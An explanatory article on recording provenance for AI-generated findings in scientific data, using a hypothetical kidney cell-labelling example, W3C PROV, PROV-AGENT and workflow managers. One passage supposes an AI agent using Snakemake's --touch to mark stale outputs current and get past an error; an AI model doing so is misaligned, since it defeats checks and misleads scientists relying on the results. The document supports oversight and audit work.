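# Marking machine-generated findings in scientific data pipelines

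## What counts as a machine-generated finding, and what a provenance record is for

Scientific datasets contain interpretations as well as measurements. A table from a biology laboratory may list each cell's type beside the raw counts, and a set of wildlife photographs may come with species names. People supply some of these interpretations and software supplies others, often in the same column. A machine-generated finding is an interpretation whose content came from a program rather than a person's judgement. An instrument's bare readout doesn't count, since it contains no interpretation.

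Provenance is the record of what a piece of data came from, what process produced it, and who or what was responsible. In *Provenance in the age of AI*, an April 2026 blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center, a research software engineer describes downloading a dataset and having no way to tell which parts came from human reasoning and which from a model.

That situation is probably common. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom said they used some form of AI every day. Most of the paper's authors work at Google or Google DeepMind. The figure covers every kind of use, so it doesn't measure how much machine output ends up in shared data. Output could plausibly get there by two routes, since the paper finds that scientists use general language models for coding and analysis, and specialised models for prediction,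 classification and generating data.

### An example: twenty clusters of cells

A hypothetical laboratory studies inflamed kidney tissue from eight patients using single-cell RNA sequencing, a method that counts the RNA copies of each active gene in each cell. The counts go through a pipeline, a chain of processing steps that each work on the output of earlier ones. An early step removes damaged cells. A later step sorts the remaining 40,000 into twenty clusters of cells with similar gene activity, and the last step names each cluster, for example "macrophage" or "B cell". Each name is an annotation, a statement that someone or something has attached to data.

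The laboratory gives this work to an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to plan steps and run tools to complete a task. The agent writes and runs the code for filtering and clustering, identifies the most active genes in each cluster and names all twenty clusters. A curator, an expert who adds, checks and corrects database records, approves twelve of the names before running out of time. The laboratory deposits the whole table in a public repository, with the names in a column headed "cell type". A year later, a group that studies transplants downloads the table and uses that column to compare inflamed kidneys with healthy ones.

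Suppose one of the eight unchecked names is wrong. The agent called cluster 17 "regulatory T cells", which restrain immune responses, because the cells had switched on a gene called FOXP3. But they are ordinary activated T cells, which in humans also switch on FOXP3 temporarily. The transplant group then reports that inflamed kidneys are full of cells that calm inflammation. In the column, the wrong name looks no different from the twelve that an expert approved.

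Only the laboratory and its mistake are invented. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) describes agents that take instructions in plain language, choose algorithms and parameters to suit the data, and run the code. *CellMaster* (2026) describes an agent that labels cell types using a language model's general knowledge rather than a fixed list of marker genes.

### Five origins

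Cluster 17 could have got its name in any of five ways, and each leaves different things to save.

| Origin | How cluster 17 gets its name | What somebody needs to repeat the step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | A person wrote a rule: where FOXP3 is active, write "regulatory T cell" | The script, its software versions and its input |
| Trained predictor | A statistical model, which learned from cells that experts had already named, picks the closest type | The same, plus the exact trained model |
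| Language model | A general model receives the cluster's top genes in a single prompt and returns a name | The prompt, model version and settings; even then the answer may change |
| AI agent | A language model plans the analysis, writes and runs code, looks at the results and settles on a name | The code it wrote, plus every prompt, tool call and intermediate output |
| Machine draft that a person approved | Any of the other four proposes the name and a curator accepts it | Whatever the draft needed, plus who approved it and what they looked at |

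All five can produce the same wrong name, because FOXP3 is as misleading in a rule as in a prompt. The origin of the error still matters for what to do next. A faulty rule repeats its mistake in every dataset where the same conditions hold, so finding one instance exposes the rest, whereas an agent may make a mistake in one run and not in the next.

An agent can be hard to distinguish from a language model from the outside because it contains one. *scPilot* (2026) includes both. With its one-step prompt, the model receives the top genes of each cluster and is told to return only a list of names, so the output contains no reasons. Its agent loop runs the analysis in stages and logs the intermediate outputs and reasoning, which a biologist can then audit.

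*CellMaster* provides a reason to treat human approval as a separate origin. Across nine datasets, its agent beat the most accurate rival tools by 7.1% when working alone and by 18.6% when a person refined its answers. The rivals included the trained predictors CellTypist and scTab. Both modes yield a plain list of cell types, so a reader who has only the list cannot tell which accuracy to expect. The people in that test corrected the agent's answers, though. A curator who only ticks a box may add much less, but the word "approved" covers both cases.

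One table can also contain results with different origins. Once the kidney laboratory saves the agent's clustering code, it is a fixed script that can sort the cells without further help from a model. The cluster names, however, came directly from the model's judgement.

### Labels and traces

A label is a short field that gives a record's origin, such as "AI-generated, unreviewed". Evidence codes in biological databases, which give the kind of evidence behind an annotation, are similar. A trace is the detailed log of the process: inputs, code, prompts, model calls, outputs and choices.

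The blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center ends with a machine-readable label of its own AI use, in a format that the post's author helped to build. The label lists the model as Gemini 3.1, the level of AI use as "moderate" and, by the author's own report, the proportions as mostly human. It also includes drafting among the tasks for which the author used AI, but doesn't show how much of the drafting AI did. A transcript of the session could show that, but a reader can take in the label in ten seconds, and software can filter thousands of datasets by such labels.

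Work on traces usually starts from the distinction between prospective and retrospective provenance in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023). The paper concerns a packaging format for research data and builds on W3C PROV, the web's general standard for provenance. Prospective provenance describes the plan, including the processing steps and the data and software they depend on, while retrospective provenance describes what happened when the plan ran. An agent blurs this distinction because it may write much of the plan during the run and revise it after each result, so a trace of its work has to capture the planning too.

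To achieve that, Barnes (2026), an astronomer, proposes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that researchers publish the agent's instruction files, the full transcript of prompts, the model behind each prompt and the change history of the code. He also proposes a "supervision log" that lists every change to a file, when it was made, and who or what made it. In the kidney laboratory, the log would show a name that the curator had retyped by hand, which the transcript would not. It would also show a subtler fault that Barnes describes, in which an agent alters an early script after later steps have used its output, leaving the final result out of date without anyone knowing.

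### Running the analysis again

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means consistent results across studies that ask the same question and each collect their own data. An outsider who gets the kidney laboratory's table from the laboratory's own sequencing files has reproduced it. To replicate the result, the outsider would need tissue from other patients.

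With an AI agent, using "the same methods" can mean either re-execution (running the saved code again on the saved data) or regeneration (asking the model or agent to do the task again). Regeneration may produce different code or a different answer. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) got varying estimates from repeated runs of identical prompts on identical data.

Barnes puts re-execution and regeneration at separate levels of a six-level scale for AI-assisted work. For re-execution, at Level 3, researchers publish instructions for rebuilding the software environment, along with hashes of the output files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes, so others can check whether their output matches the original exactly. For regeneration, at Level 5, a researcher builds a new pipeline from the published description, with at least one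 different agent. The new output will almost never match byte for byte, so the original authors must publish in advance the range of values they would accept for each result. Barnes concedes that his ideas are "proposals at best or assertions at worst", and the software he built for the scale only supports it up to Level 3.

Ranges work better for a temperature or a slope than for a cell name. The kidney laboratory would have to decide what share of cells may change type between runs, and whether "T cell" agrees with "regulatory T cell". Re-execution can also produce a misleading match. If the agent typed its twenty names into the script as a lookup list, every re-execution will reproduce them exactly, including the name for cluster 17. That match shows the file is intact, but it isn't evidence that the agent, or anyone else, would choose those names again.

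Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, show that a regenerated analysis can work and still differ from the original. Their agent built a simulation of water pushing oil through underground rock, then described it at three levels of detail: a prompt meant to recreate it exactly, a technical report, and a journal-style paragraph. Three fresh agents each rebuilt the model from one description. All three simulations ran and looked physically plausible, but none matched the original. Even the agent given the prompt, which included the random seed, drew the random numbers in a different order, so its rock properties were distributed differently from the original's.

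The agent that worked from the report treated the fluids as incompressible, whereas the original agent had treated them as compressible, so the water moved quite differently. The original agent had never decided on compressibility. It had called a function that made the fluid compressible by default, so neither its log of assumptions nor the report mentioned it. Lie and colleagues conclude that repeating a result requires the code, its parameters and the exact software versions, while understanding the agent's choices requires the prompts and logs. Their experiment used one agent per description, so it cannot separate the effect of a vaguer description from ordinary variation between runs. Even so, any trace that consists only of an agent's stated decisions can omit choices made by software defaults.

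### What the FAIR principles ask for

*The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) was the first formal publication of the best-known guidance on sharing research data. Under these principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (in formats and vocabularies that other systems can use) and reusable, for machines as well as people. The principles are deliberately general, and Wilkinson and colleagues state that they are neither a standard nor a specification.

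One of them, R1.2, reads "(Meta)data are associated with detailed provenance", where metadata means the description that accompanies the data. GO FAIR, an initiative that promotes the principles, explains that depositors should describe who generated or collected the data and how they processed it. The kidney laboratory can truthfully write that it generated the data by sequencing and clustering, without mentioning the agent. FAIR itself does not require anyone to say whether a human or a machine made a given statement.

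The tests for R1.2 do not check whether machine-generated findings are marked. *Detailed Provenance* (Schultes, Bonino and colleagues, 2017) proposed a measure that covers "who/what/when" and "why/how". The word "what" could include software, but the procedure checks only that the depositor has linked to recognised vocabularies for such information. An automated test, OpenAIRE's *(meta)data are associated with detailed provenance*, looks for a creator, a contributor, a date, a version and a link to a related item. The kidney table could pass with all twenty names unmarked.

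Some communities have added the missing question themselves. NFDI4Culture, a German consortium for data on cultural heritage, asks depositors in its guidance *R1.2 (Meta)data are associated with detailed provenance* whether the data were "machine-generated or manually/intellectually created". This is an improvement, but a single answer for a whole dataset is of little use when the dataset is mixed. The kidney laboratory would have to answer "both", and would need a label on each name to distinguish cluster 17 from its neighbours.

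### Three uses of the record

Provenance records take time to write and store, so they need to be useful in practice. Their first use is repeating a result, which depends almost entirely on the trace. A label adds little beyond a warning that re-execution and regeneration may give different results.

*The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, asks that AI-assisted papers come with model versions, settings, prompts and processing steps so that outsiders can evaluate the results. It adds that computational reproducibility does not establish that the assumptions were valid, so a repeated result can still be wrong. Reviewing a result is therefore a separate use of the record from repeating it. For the kidney table, a label on each name would direct a reviewer to the eight that nobody checked, and the trace would show that the name of cluster 17 rested on one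 gene. Labels may matter more as volumes grow, because reviewers who cannot read everything need some basis for choosing what to check. Barnes reckons that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes and that validating them can take a person days or weeks, and the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported substantial demand for checking AI output.

The remaining use is finding and correcting errors after publication. If researchers discover that a model has a bias, a record of which model did which task lets them trace the affected work, a benefit Barnes also mentions. The correction then has to reach everyone who copied the data, and also the source if a later user found the error. Drawing on experience in ecology, Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues (2026) argue in *From FAIR to AI-FAIR* that this seldom happens. As data pass from collectors to aggregators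 to models, the chain of provenance often weakens or breaks at each handover, and corrected species names and error flags rarely return to the people who gathered the data. The paper proposes better metadata and does not measure how often these failures occur. In the kidney example, if the transplant group kept the cell names but dropped the cluster numbers and the version of the table, they would have nothing to search for when told that cluster 17 is wrong.

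## What formal provenance models can say about an AI agent

Provenance records are easier to search and combine when they share a structure. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its core, a small vocabulary into which different systems can translate their records so that other programs can import and query them. PROV is older than language-model agents, but many proposals for recording what such agents do still start from it. For example, *ProvCards* (November 2026) uses PROV's types for records that should work with any workflow software.

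### Three types and seven relations

PROV describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. In the kidney laboratory, the gene counts and the name of cluster 17 are entities, clustering is an activity, and the curator is an agent.

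PROV uses "agent" much more broadly than the term "AI agent" does. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or any piece of software that bears responsibility, and one example in the 2013 text is a grammar checker. PROV has had a type for running software, SoftwareAgent, from the start, so an AI agent can be a PROV agent without any change to the standard.

Relations connect the three types. Their names are in the past tense because they record what happened and not what somebody planned.

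| Relation | Meaning | In the kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | The naming step used a list of cluster 17's most active genes |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | The naming step produced the name "regulatory T cells" |
| wasDerivedFrom | Somebody or something transformed, updated or built on one entity to make another | The deposited table builds on the names |
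| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity and some responsibility for it | The AI agent carried out the naming step |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity | The table is the laboratory's |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The AI agent worked for the laboratory |
| wasInvalidatedBy | An activity ended an entity's availability | A correction withdraws the name |

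In PROV, using something is different from deriving a result from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV has no test for when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record decides.

In PROV, the relation wasAttributedTo is a shortcut for cases where the activity is unknown or irrelevant, and it makes an AI agent easy to omit. A laboratory can truthfully and validly attribute a whole table to itself without mentioning the AI agent. Even a record that includes the AI agent may not identify it as software, because an agent's type is optional.

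PROV is better at recording human approval. When a curator approves a name, the text may stay the same while its status changes from draft to approved. Moreau and Missier treat this kind of change as the end of one entity and the start of another, as when a traffic light goes from green to red. The approved name can therefore be a new entity that a review activity made from the machine's draft. The record can also list what the review used. If it used only the draft name, the curator probably approved the name without checking the evidence. If it also used the gene list, the curator at least had the evidence available.

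### The kidney table as a graph

PROV has a plain notation, PROV-N, in which each line states one fact. Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, use it to trace a newspaper chart back to a government dataset. The same notation can describe how cluster 17 got its name and what happened to the name afterwards. This listing omits the lines that would declare each entity and activity:

```
agent(ai_agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
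agent(laboratory, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])

used(clustering, counts)
wasGeneratedBy(clusters, clustering)
used(ranking, clusters)
used(ranking, counts)
wasGeneratedBy(genes17, ranking)
used(naming17, genes17)
wasGeneratedBy(name17, naming17)
wasAssociatedWith(naming17, ai_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(ai_agent, laboratory)

used(assembly, clusters)
used(assembly, name17)
wasGeneratedBy(table, assembly)
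used(comparison, table)
wasGeneratedBy(claim, comparison)
```

Each relation joins two items, so together they form a graph. By convention the arrows that join entities and activities point from the future to the past, from a result to whatever it came from. A backward query follows the arrows. To find out what produced the name of cluster 17, a program would take these steps:

1. Start at `name17`. The relation wasGeneratedBy leads to the activity `naming17`.
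2. That activity used `genes17`, the list of the cluster's most active genes. The AI agent was responsible for it and acted for the laboratory.
3. The gene list came from `ranking`, which used `clusters` and `counts`.
4. The clusters came from `clustering`, which used `counts`. No line shows where the counts came from, so the query ends there.

The curator doesn't appear in the answer. The same query on one of the twelve approved names would pass through a review activity first, so a program could tell checked names from unchecked ones even if the table had no labels.

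A forward query follows the arrows in reverse to find what depends on the name. The only activity that used `name17` is `assembly`, which generated the deposited table. The transplant group's `comparison` used that table and generated `claim`, the group's conclusion about inflamed kidneys. If the name is wrong, that claim needs rechecking.

This query can return too many results. Suppose the transplant group also used the table to count the cells from each patient. That count doesn't depend on any cell name, but the query still returns it because it is downstream of `name17`. A query that followed only wasDerivedFrom would avoid this false alarm if the group had recorded exactly which results derived from which names. Few people are likely to record that much, and when looking for errors, it is usually safer to return too many results than too few.

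The query also has to cross from one organisation's record to another's. In Gil and Miles's example, a newspaper, a chart company and a government agency each write their own statements but refer to shared items by the same identifiers. The transplant group would need to do the same. If it recorded its input as a local file with a new name, and nobody linked that file to the deposited table, the forward query would stop at the table.

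Once the laboratory learns of the mistake, it can add a line stating that a correction invalidated `name17`. PROV then treats the name as no longer available for use. Moreau and Missier's reasons for invalidation include destruction, consumption, expiry and a change of attribute. None of them is that the entity was false, so the laboratory would have to record that in an attribute of its own.

### What plain PROV leaves open

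Moreau and Missier define no attributes specific to SoftwareAgent. The graph above therefore shows that software named the cluster, but has no standard place for the model's version or settings. *LLMography* (2026), a proposal for documenting conversations with AI, lists other things that general provenance models don't specify, including prompts, corrections, rejected alternatives and human validation. PROV lets anyone add attributes, but if one laboratory writes "model" and another writes "llm_version", a query that works on one record will miss the same information in the other.

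It is also unclear whether a laboratory should list the model as a PROV agent, since it helped to make the choice, or as an entity that the naming step used, like a reference file. PROV permits both. A backward query that follows only the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` relations would find the model only if it was listed as an entity.

PROV can represent plans that change during a run. It can link an agent to the plan it followed, and it treats the plan as an entity with its own history. Each rewritten plan can be recorded as a revision of the previous one, made by an activity that used the latest results. The person or program that writes the record determines what a plan should contain.

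PROV can also express a chain of responsibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) maps it onto a system in which one AI agent directs others. A subagent makes a tool call on behalf of an orchestrator, which acts on behalf of people. Moreau and Missier state that such a chain doesn't settle how much responsibility each party bears. For the kidney table, an investigator could use the chain to find out whom to ask about cluster 17, but not to decide whether the fault lay with the person who set up the agent or the one who published its output unchecked.

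Another gap is that the record does not show what kind of step an activity was. In the listing, `ranking` and `naming17` have the same form, though the first is a calculation and the second a language model's judgement. In *Workflow as Knowledge*, Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti (2026) propose marking deterministic calculations that others can replay as "derive" and a model's judgements as "infer". For an "infer" step, the record should keep the context the model received and the type of answer expected. Random methods can count as "derive" if the record includes the seed, the inputs and the version of the algorithm, so most clustering would qualify. The proposal has no implementation yet, but the distinction would let a reviewer go straight to the steps where a model exercised judgement.

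### PROV-AGENT and Flowcept

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend PROV with types for AI agents. Most of them work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where AI agents have begun to take part in long chains of experiments and simulations. They say existing software often logs prompts and responses separately from the rest of the workflow, which makes it hard to see what a response later affected. PROV-AGENT records prompts and responses in the same graph as the ordinary workflow steps.

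| PROV-AGENT type | What it records | For cluster 17 |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | An AI agent, as a kind of PROV agent | The laboratory's agent |
| AgentTool | An activity: one run of a tool by the agent | The naming function, run on cluster 17 |
| AIModelInvocation | An activity: one call to a model | The request for a name |
| Prompt | An entity: what the agent sent to the model | The gene list and the instruction to name the cluster |
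| AIModel | The model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its output is | The language model behind the agent |
| ResponseData | An entity: what the model returned | "Regulatory T cells", with any reason given |

The types fit together through PROV's existing relations. A model call uses a prompt and a model, and it generates a response, which the record attributes to the AI agent. The relation `wasInformedBy` links the tool run to the model call, which in PROV means that the run used something the call had produced. With these additions, a backward query from `name17` reaches the exact prompt, the model and its settings, and then the gene list and the counts. They also settle where to put the model, as something used by the AI agent, which bears the responsibility.

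Souza and colleagues collect this information with Flowcept, open-source software that records provenance while a workflow runs. Programmers mark a Python function with a decorator, a line placed above the function that adds behaviour without changing its code. When the AI agent runs a marked function, Flowcept records the inputs, the output and the AI agent responsible. For the naming function, the inputs would include the gene list and the output would be the name. A separate object, called a wrapper, records the model call inside the function. It passes the prompt to the model and returns the answer, saving both along with the model's name, provider and settings.

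The tools that Souza and colleagues record this way follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. These tools have defined inputs and outputs, so a decorator can capture the necessary information without being written for a particular scientific subject.

How complete the graph is depends on how the software captures provenance. According to Flowcept's *Provenance Capture Methods*, the software records failed function calls and their error messages. But if someone has switched instrumentation off in the settings file, a marked function runs normally and leaves no record. Flowcept may also replace an input with an identifier if it cannot convert the input to text, and users can choose to drop large inputs. If either happened to the gene counts, the kidney laboratory would have to save that file separately and link the record to it.

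The stored records are simpler than the paper's model. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* explains that the software expresses wasInformedBy by giving tool runs and model calls the same agent identifier. If the kidney agent made twenty model calls for twenty names, a shared identifier alone wouldn't show which call informed which name. A query would need other fields, such as timings or links between tasks. The identifier also doesn't record the direction of the relation, and the documentation reverses the direction given in the paper, with the tool informing the model call.

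### A demonstration on a metal printer

Souza and colleagues tried PROV-AGENT on a 3D printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge. The printer builds a metal part layer by layer, and sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model predicts the results of different choices for the coming layers, and a separate routine scores those choices. An AI agent then sends the scores, along with context such as earlier decisions and user guidance, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which picks an option. Since each decision becomes an input to the next, a single bad choice could affect the rest of the print, which may run to thousands of layers.

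The paper describes five queries on the resulting graph. The first traces a decision back through the scores and the physics model to the sensor data. If someone spots a hallucinated decision at layer 2, another query retrieves the prompt and response behind it. Forward queries follow a decision through the later layers to find everything it influenced.

This shows that the graph can hold the links the queries need, but it is weak evidence about how the system would perform in practice. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The paper gives no figures for how much the capture slows a workflow or how often it misses something. The implementation recorded only the AI agent's name and identifier, although the model can hold more,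 such as the version of the agent's tools. If someone rewrote one of those tools between two prints, the record of the AI agent would be the same for both.

The hallucination query also depends on someone first noticing the bad decision. In the kidney example, PROV-AGENT would help the laboratory investigate cluster 17 once a user complained, but nothing in the graph would have led the user to complain.

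A follow-up by the same group, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), made the records easier to query. It tested LLaMA, GPT, Gemini and Claude models on different kinds of provenance query. It also tried the resulting assistant on a computational chemistry workflow and reports that the answers were accurate. The current version of Flowcept includes a chat panel that can highlight everything upstream and downstream of a chosen item. But the follow-up evaluates querying, so it doesn't measure how much of an AI agent's work goes unrecorded.

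### Work that the decorators miss

A decorator records only the functions that somebody has marked. Many AI agents write their own scripts and run them from a shell, the text interface to an operating system. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), a paper about supercomputers, argues that this leaves no natural point at which to record provenance. Conventional workflow software can record it because people declare the steps in advance. With an AI agent, a reviewer may be unable to tell which run produced the published result and which were abandoned attempts. A reader would want to know, for example, if the kidney agent had clustered the cells six different ways before it settled on twenty clusters.

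One response is to rebuild the graph afterwards. *AgentTrails* (2026) works out from AI agents' raw logs which steps depended on which, and lines up several runs of the same task so that people can compare them. This needs no decorators and suits tasks where repeated runs differ. However, the logs are chronological and leave dependencies implicit, so the links in a rebuilt graph are inferred, whereas Flowcept observes a function's inputs directly.

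*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that recording everything in a workflow with dozens of calls, several subagents and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that is hard to query quickly. One option it raises is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. That would save space, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky. In the oil simulation by Lie and colleagues, a software default that the agent never mentioned changed the result, and that choice would probably have been recorded only in a summary.

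### Decisions by models without prompts

PROV-AGENT assumes a model that receives a prompt and returns a response, but many models used in science work differently. Some sort inputs into classes, and others, called surrogates, replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. In the September 2026 review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir argues that these models need decision provenance too, which records not only the order in which tasks ran but also why the workflow took one path rather than another.

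Alnasir lists what such a record may need: the model and its version, the exact input and how the workflow had prepared it, the settings, any estimate of uncertainty, the rule that turned the output into a decision, and the action that followed. For example, suppose that early in the kidney pipeline a trained classifier gives every cell a probability of being damaged, and the pipeline removes all cells above 0.8. An ordinary PROV graph would show that filtering used the raw counts and generated a smaller set, but not that the cut-off was 0.8 or that a whole group of stressed but healthy cells scored 0.82.

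Discarded items are a particular problem because a backward query has to start from something that exists. Alnasir describes a real case, the IMPECCABLE project, which searched for COVID-19 drugs by using machine learning to narrow a vast set of candidate molecules before running computationally intensive physics calculations. A molecule that the model rejected has no later results to trace back from. Alnasir concludes that the record must keep the model and threshold used to eliminate each molecule, because both affect how scientists should interpret the final shortlist.

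Some of the software for this exists. Flowcept can log each call to a neural network built with the PyTorch library, and doesn't need a prompt to do so. The code that applies the cut-off and removes cells would usually be outside the network, so somebody would have to mark it separately.

Other parts of the problem are unsolved. Some workflows retrain their models on new results, and Alnasir asks whether a retrained model should count as a new component or as the same component in a new state. Depending on the answer, a search for everything affected by one faulty model could return a week's work or a year's. An exact replay of such a workflow may also be impossible. Alnasir suggests that researchers state which weaker standard they are aiming for, such as the same decisions, statistically equivalent results, or a reconstruction of the evidence behind each decision. This narrative review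 uses hand-picked sources and does not test whether decision provenance improves the science. Still, its argument about eliminated candidates seems right to the extent that a shortlist is hard to interpret without knowing how the other candidates were eliminated.

### Complete records of false findings

Even if the kidney laboratory recorded every step, prompt and threshold, the graph would still describe a wrong cell name, and it would pass PROV's formal checks. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) explains that validation ensures a record represents a consistent history. Validation can catch an activity that used a file before the file existed, but it cannot check whether the cells in cluster 17 are regulatory T cells.

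According to the documentation for prov, a Python library for writing PROV, two people may make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both will be valid. For example, one record might attribute the name to the AI agent and another to the curator. PROV addresses this by letting a set of statements have its own provenance, so that a reader can at least find out who made each assertion and when.

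*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that PROV can express much of what an AI agent does, directly or in a weaker form, but has no direct way to state that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that such links belong in the record, because a log of prompts, tool calls and timestamps isn't sufficient for auditing scientific work. A link from the name "regulatory T cells" to FOXP3 alone would show a reviewer how thin the evidence was. But someone or something has to compare the evidence with the claim and judge that FOXP3 supports the name. If the model that chose the name also makes that judgement, it may repeat the mistake that led it to a wrong name.

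A provenance graph can record a model's explanation for its answer, but it can't establish that the stated reason produced the answer. The saved response for cluster 17 might state that FOXP3 is active and that the cells are therefore regulatory T cells. The graph records that this text came from that model call. It doesn't show that FOXP3 decided the answer, since the model might have returned the same name because of other genes in the list and still given FOXP3 as the reason. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, describes the links in its records as structural and makes no claim about what caused a choice. It contrasts them with AttriGuard, a tool that looks for causes by replaying an AI agent's steps under altered conditions. The laboratory could try something similar by sending the saved prompt several times with FOXP3 in the gene list and several times without it, then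 comparing how often the model answers "regulatory T cells".

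## What workflow managers record when an AI agent takes part in an analysis

Flowcept records only the functions that a programmer has marked, but many laboratories already use workflow managers, which run the steps of an analysis in order and log each one. Ellerm, Adams and colleagues (2025) put the number of such systems at more than 300 in *Design and Application of Provenance within Distributed Workflow Management Systems*. Nextflow, Snakemake and Galaxy are among the best known in bioinformatics. The Common Workflow Language (CWL) is a standard way to describe a workflow, and several programs can run workflows written in it.

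### Tasks, containers and caches

The person who writes a workflow divides the analysis into tasks and declares each task's inputs and outputs. In the kidney laboratory, a filtering task would turn the raw counts into a smaller file, and a clustering task would take that file as its input. The manager uses these declarations to work out the order in which the tasks run.

Each task can run in a container, which packages a program with the other software it needs. This protects the result from upgrades to the laboratory's computers. Alnasir points out that a container image does not identify a model's weights, the random seed, the hardware or the branches the workflow took. If the model runs on another company's servers, the container holds only the code that contacts the model.

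Workflow managers are also designed to avoid repeating work. Before Nextflow runs a task, it computes a hash from the task's script, inputs and container and a session identifier, among other things listed in Nextflow's *Caching and resuming*. When somebody resumes an earlier run, Nextflow looks for a stored task with the same hash and reuses its output files if they still exist and the task ended without an error.

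By default, Nextflow hashes an input file's path, size and time of last modification instead of its contents, which are the usual basis for a hash. This is faster for very large files but makes the record less useful to outsiders. *Getting started with data lineage*, by Nextflow's developer Seqera, shows records for two copies of one report, one in a working folder and the other in a results folder. The copies are exactly the same size, but their checksums differ, apparently because their paths and modification times differ. Someone who downloaded the kidney table couldn't use a checksum like that to confirm that the copy was intact, so the laboratory would also have to publish a hash of the file's contents.

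### What the logs contain by default

| System | Default record | What needs a setting or a command |
|---|---|---|
| Nextflow | A cache entry for each task, and a working folder with its script and output | Data lineage, which links an output file to the task, run and code behind it |
| Snakemake | Details of how it made each output file, so that it can detect changes in code, inputs, parameters or software | An HTML report with run times, the order of the steps and provenance |
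| Galaxy | A history of the user's data and workflow runs | An export of the history or of a single run |
| CWL | Depends on the program that runs the workflow | A CWLProv package, if the program is cwltool, the reference implementation |

Nextflow's lineage feature lets users trace a published file back to the task that made it and then to that task's inputs, as they can with PROV. But Seqera still calls the feature experimental, and users have to switch it on.

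Lineage also leaves out failed tasks. If the task that names the kidney clusters crashed twice because a model returned unusable text, then succeeded on the third attempt, the lineage would describe only the third attempt. Resumed runs can also be confusing, because a reused task stays linked to the run that first executed it. If a resumed run reused the naming task, a search for that run's tasks would miss it, but a search by session would find it.

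Snakemake decides what to rerun by checking for changes in code, inputs, parameters, software and file dates. Its `--touch` option marks output files as up to date without running anything. Snakemake's *Command line interface* recommends this only as a last resort, because the files lose their provenance. An AI agent with access to the command line could use `--touch` to get past a persistent error, which would make the old files look current.

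Snakemake's own report isn't a PROV record, but outside software can produce one. makeprov's *Snakemake integration* describes a tool that records each job as a PROV activity and each file as a PROV entity, and can include that record in Snakemake's report.

### Packaging a run for other people

A log on the laboratory's own computer is of little use to the transplant group, but three formats package a run so that others can read it.

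CWLProv stores a CWL workflow together with its data and a PROV account of the run. Because it is built around CWL, it doesn't suit every manager. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* identifies this lack of a format shared across managers as a general problem, and offers Workflow Run RO-Crate as a solution. That format has three levels of detail:

| Level | What it describes | What the transplant group would learn |
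|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | Somebody ran a tool, with these inputs and outputs | Some software turned the counts into named clusters |
| Workflow Run Crate | The tool was a workflow, which the package includes | This particular workflow turned the counts into named clusters |
| Provenance Run Crate | Each step of the run had its own inputs and outputs | The naming step received this gene list and returned "regulatory T cells" |

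Galaxy exports single runs at the middle level, which Ellerm and colleagues describe as treating the workflow as a black box. The package contains more than that level requires. According to Galaxy Project's *Exporting structured data like RO-Crate or BioComputeObjects* (2023), it also holds Galaxy's log information and the workflow's definition in several formats, including CWL. A person could probably use these to work out what the naming step did, but software that reads only the standard description might not be able to.

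Users can export an RO-Crate package from Galaxy without knowing what RO-Crate is, because the software fills in the description from information it already holds (Chadwick, 2026, *Highlighting RO-Crate Features in Galaxy*). They can send the package straight to a repository such as Zenodo, or load it back into Galaxy and run the workflow on different data.

Galaxy can also export a BioCompute Object, a format standardised by the engineering body IEEE in 2020 and designed partly for regulators. It describes the purpose of an analysis, its steps, software, parameters and data, and the errors its authors consider acceptable. It also has fields for reviewers' names and the status of their review, but this status applies to the whole object, so the kidney laboratory couldn't use it to show that a curator had approved twelve names out of twenty. In all three formats, a language model can appear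 like any other software.

### When an AI agent writes the workflow

An AI agent can write the workflow before a run, choose steps during the run, or produce a value inside a task. Ordinary logs work best when the agent only writes the workflow, because the manager then runs the agent's code like any other code. With lineage switched on, Nextflow saves the code's exact version, the parameters and each task's script, which is most of what someone needs to rerun the workflow.

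The log doesn't show what the laboratory asked for or that an AI agent wrote the code. Sherman, Di Tommaso and Ewels, who work on Nextflow, write that the language's newer error messages are specific enough for an AI agent to fix its own mistakes without human help. That saves time, but a pipeline corrected this way may have gone through many versions that nobody read.

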